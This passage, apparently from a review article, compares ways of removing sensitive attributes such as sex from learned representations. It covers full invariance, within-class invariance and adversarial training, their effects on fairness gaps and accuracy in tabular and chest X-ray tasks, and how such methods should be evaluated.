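| Credit default (Taiwan) | 0.75 / 0.68 / 0.75 | 0.07 / 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.08 / 0.14 / 0.01 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 0.71 / 0.64 / 0.69 | 0.21 / 0.02 / 0.10 | 0.15 / 0.11 / 0.04 |
| Edema | 0.84 / 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.15 / 0.01 / 0.05 | 0.10 / 0.05 / 0.02 |
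| Enlarged heart | 0.85 / 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.13 / 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.09 / 0.05 / 0.01 |

The Dutch data show the conflict most clearly. Full invariance nearly eliminated the parity gap, but it made the equalised-odds gap six times as large and lowered the AUROC by 0.19. Within-class invariance left the AUROC almost unchanged. A probe could still identify sex from the within-class codes with an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.52 for the fully invariant codes. This is expected because a code containing only the job label would score 0.71.

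About half of the lost accuracy came from aligning the whole code. When Parikh and colleagues aligned only the final score on the Dutch data, AUROC was 0.81 with an equally small parity gap, although the equalised-odds gap was still 0.26. An organisation that releases only decisions can therefore reach parity while losing less accuracy than one that releases codes.

According to the paper's title, removing demographic information "can create new bias". This happened on four of the five tabular datasets, but on the X-rays full invariance lowered both the parity gap and the equalised-odds gap. Ordinary training had exaggerated the difference between the sexes, with a parity gap of 0.15 for edema, whereas equal error rates would give about 0.05. A medium-strength penalty reduced the parity gap to 0.07 and the equalised-odds gap to 0.019. With the strongest penalty, the equalised-odds gap rose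 again to 0.048.

Full invariance also distorted the predicted risks. For edema, the average predicted risk was 7 percentage points too high for women and 3 points too low for men. Full invariance requires the same average prediction for both groups, so the two errors add up to roughly the difference in their base rates.

Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. The base-rate bound also holds for the observed rates in any test sample, so none of the 2,040 evaluations on tabular data could have fallen below it. The paper's seed-by-seed results for within-class invariance differ from its main table. The equalised-odds gap on Adult is 0.41 to 0.48 in the seed-by-seed results but 0.08 in the main table, and on the Dutch data it is 0.06 to 0.07 rather than 0.03.

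### When removal can improve accuracy

In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) argue that removing c cannot be both effective and harmless if the test data have the same distribution as the training data. Removal is effective if it takes out information about c that ordinary training would have encoded, and harmless if the code still holds all the input's information about y at test time. They divide an input's features into those that the disease causes and those that c causes.

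Their proof assumes that ordinary training encodes only what helps to predict y. Removal can then have an effect only if the features caused by c help predict y in the training data, since ordinary training would otherwise have ignored them. For removal to be harmless, those features must not help in the test data, so the training and test data must have different distributions.

The assumption is doubtful for X-rays. A probe could identify sex with an AUROC of only 0.55 from a code that contained just the edema label, but it scored 0.98 on the code learned by ordinary training. The small losses on the two X-ray tasks suggest that some of this extra information about sex may be removable with little loss of performance.

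Jones and colleagues also did 660 training runs on chest X-rays, skin images and photographs of the retina. When the training and test data matched, an adversarial method never clearly improved accuracy for either group. They then biased the training data against one group by blurring half of its positive images, deleting half of its positive cases or labelling half of them as healthy, and tested on unbiased data. The adversary helped the disadvantaged group only when the bias came from blurring and c was easy to predict from the images. When c was hard to predict, accuracy fell for both groups, perhaps because the features that reveal c also reveal the disease. An adversary for within-class invariance showed the same trends.

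The runs used settings chosen so that the training adversary did little better than always guessing the larger group. The code may still contain c even when this adversary fails to predict it, so the runs test the effects of adversarial training rather than those of successful removal.

### When full invariance is still the aim

Parikh and colleagues see no reason to prefer full invariance to within-class invariance for fairness. The case for full invariance is stronger when c is a scanner or laboratory batch, because researchers usually want to remove all trace of it. Removing it reduces accuracy only slightly if every scanner is used on a similar mix of patients. But if one scanner serves the emergency department, c and y are related and the base-rate bound applies again.

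Within-class invariance also requires labels. A hospital that adapts a classifier to a second hospital's unlabelled X-rays cannot match sick patients across the two hospitals, so it may have to match the overall distributions. If 30% of patients in one hospital and 10% in the other have pneumonia, and the overall distributions match exactly, the classifier's error rates at the two hospitals add up to at least 0.20.

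An organisation that releases codes to unknown users doesn't know which label y they will predict, and codes that are invariant within each class of one disease may not be invariant within the classes of another. *Provably Fair Representations* (2017) argues for full invariance in this case, using a bound on later classifiers' parity gaps similar to the one Madras and colleagues proved. If the aim is to hide patients' sex, the equalised-odds gap is irrelevant.

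This protection depends on how much the encoder has removed, as the review *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) emphasises. *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (2024) trained codes with one label and tested them on other tasks. On health records, the codes sometimes produced larger parity gaps than an unfair baseline on tasks only weakly related to the training label. Fully invariant codes would have produced no gaps, so these codes must still have contained information about c.

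### Fair results without removal

A classifier can also become fairer while its codes still reveal c. In Parikh and colleagues' separate runs with a single adversary, probes still identified sex almost perfectly, but the parity gap for edema was 0.07 and the equalised-odds gap was 0.03. Both gaps were less than half the values for ordinary training in the table. Diagnostic AUROC had not fallen, so weaker diagnosis does not explain the smaller gaps. The final layer may have relied less on the information about sex that remained in the code.

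*Intersectional Invariant Learning for Fair Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports a similar separation. Its method constrains only the detector's output, and a linear probe showed that its features were not the most invariant of the four models compared.

The decision threshold can also make a gap nearly disappear. On Adult, the fully invariant codes had an equalised-odds gap of 0.40 at a threshold of about 0.17 but only 0.06 at 0.5, where the classifier flags so few people that the groups' rates can hardly differ.

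Conversely, predictions can be unfair even when the adversary fails. In *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021) trained a face recognition system against an adversary that predicted gender. The adversary's accuracy fell from 97% to what it would get by always guessing the same gender. When the training altered women's features, the accuracy gap between men and women widened from 4.6 to 8.4 percentage points. When it altered men's, the gap narrowed to 1.8 points, but accuracy fell from 94.1% to 87.7% for men and from 89.5% to 85.9% for women. Cherepanova and colleagues call the features independent of gender, but they report only the training adversary's accuracy, which isn't enough to show independence.

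Researchers comparing removal methods should therefore plot task accuracy against leakage measured with new probes, and report fairness gaps separately for a stated classifier and threshold. Each method needs a curve over several penalty strengths, because a constant code has no leakage but is useless. For codes meant for unknown users, the plot should cover tasks not used in training. It should also mark the leakage that y alone would cause, which is an AUROC of 0.55 in the edema example, because no code that identifies every case of edema can leak less.
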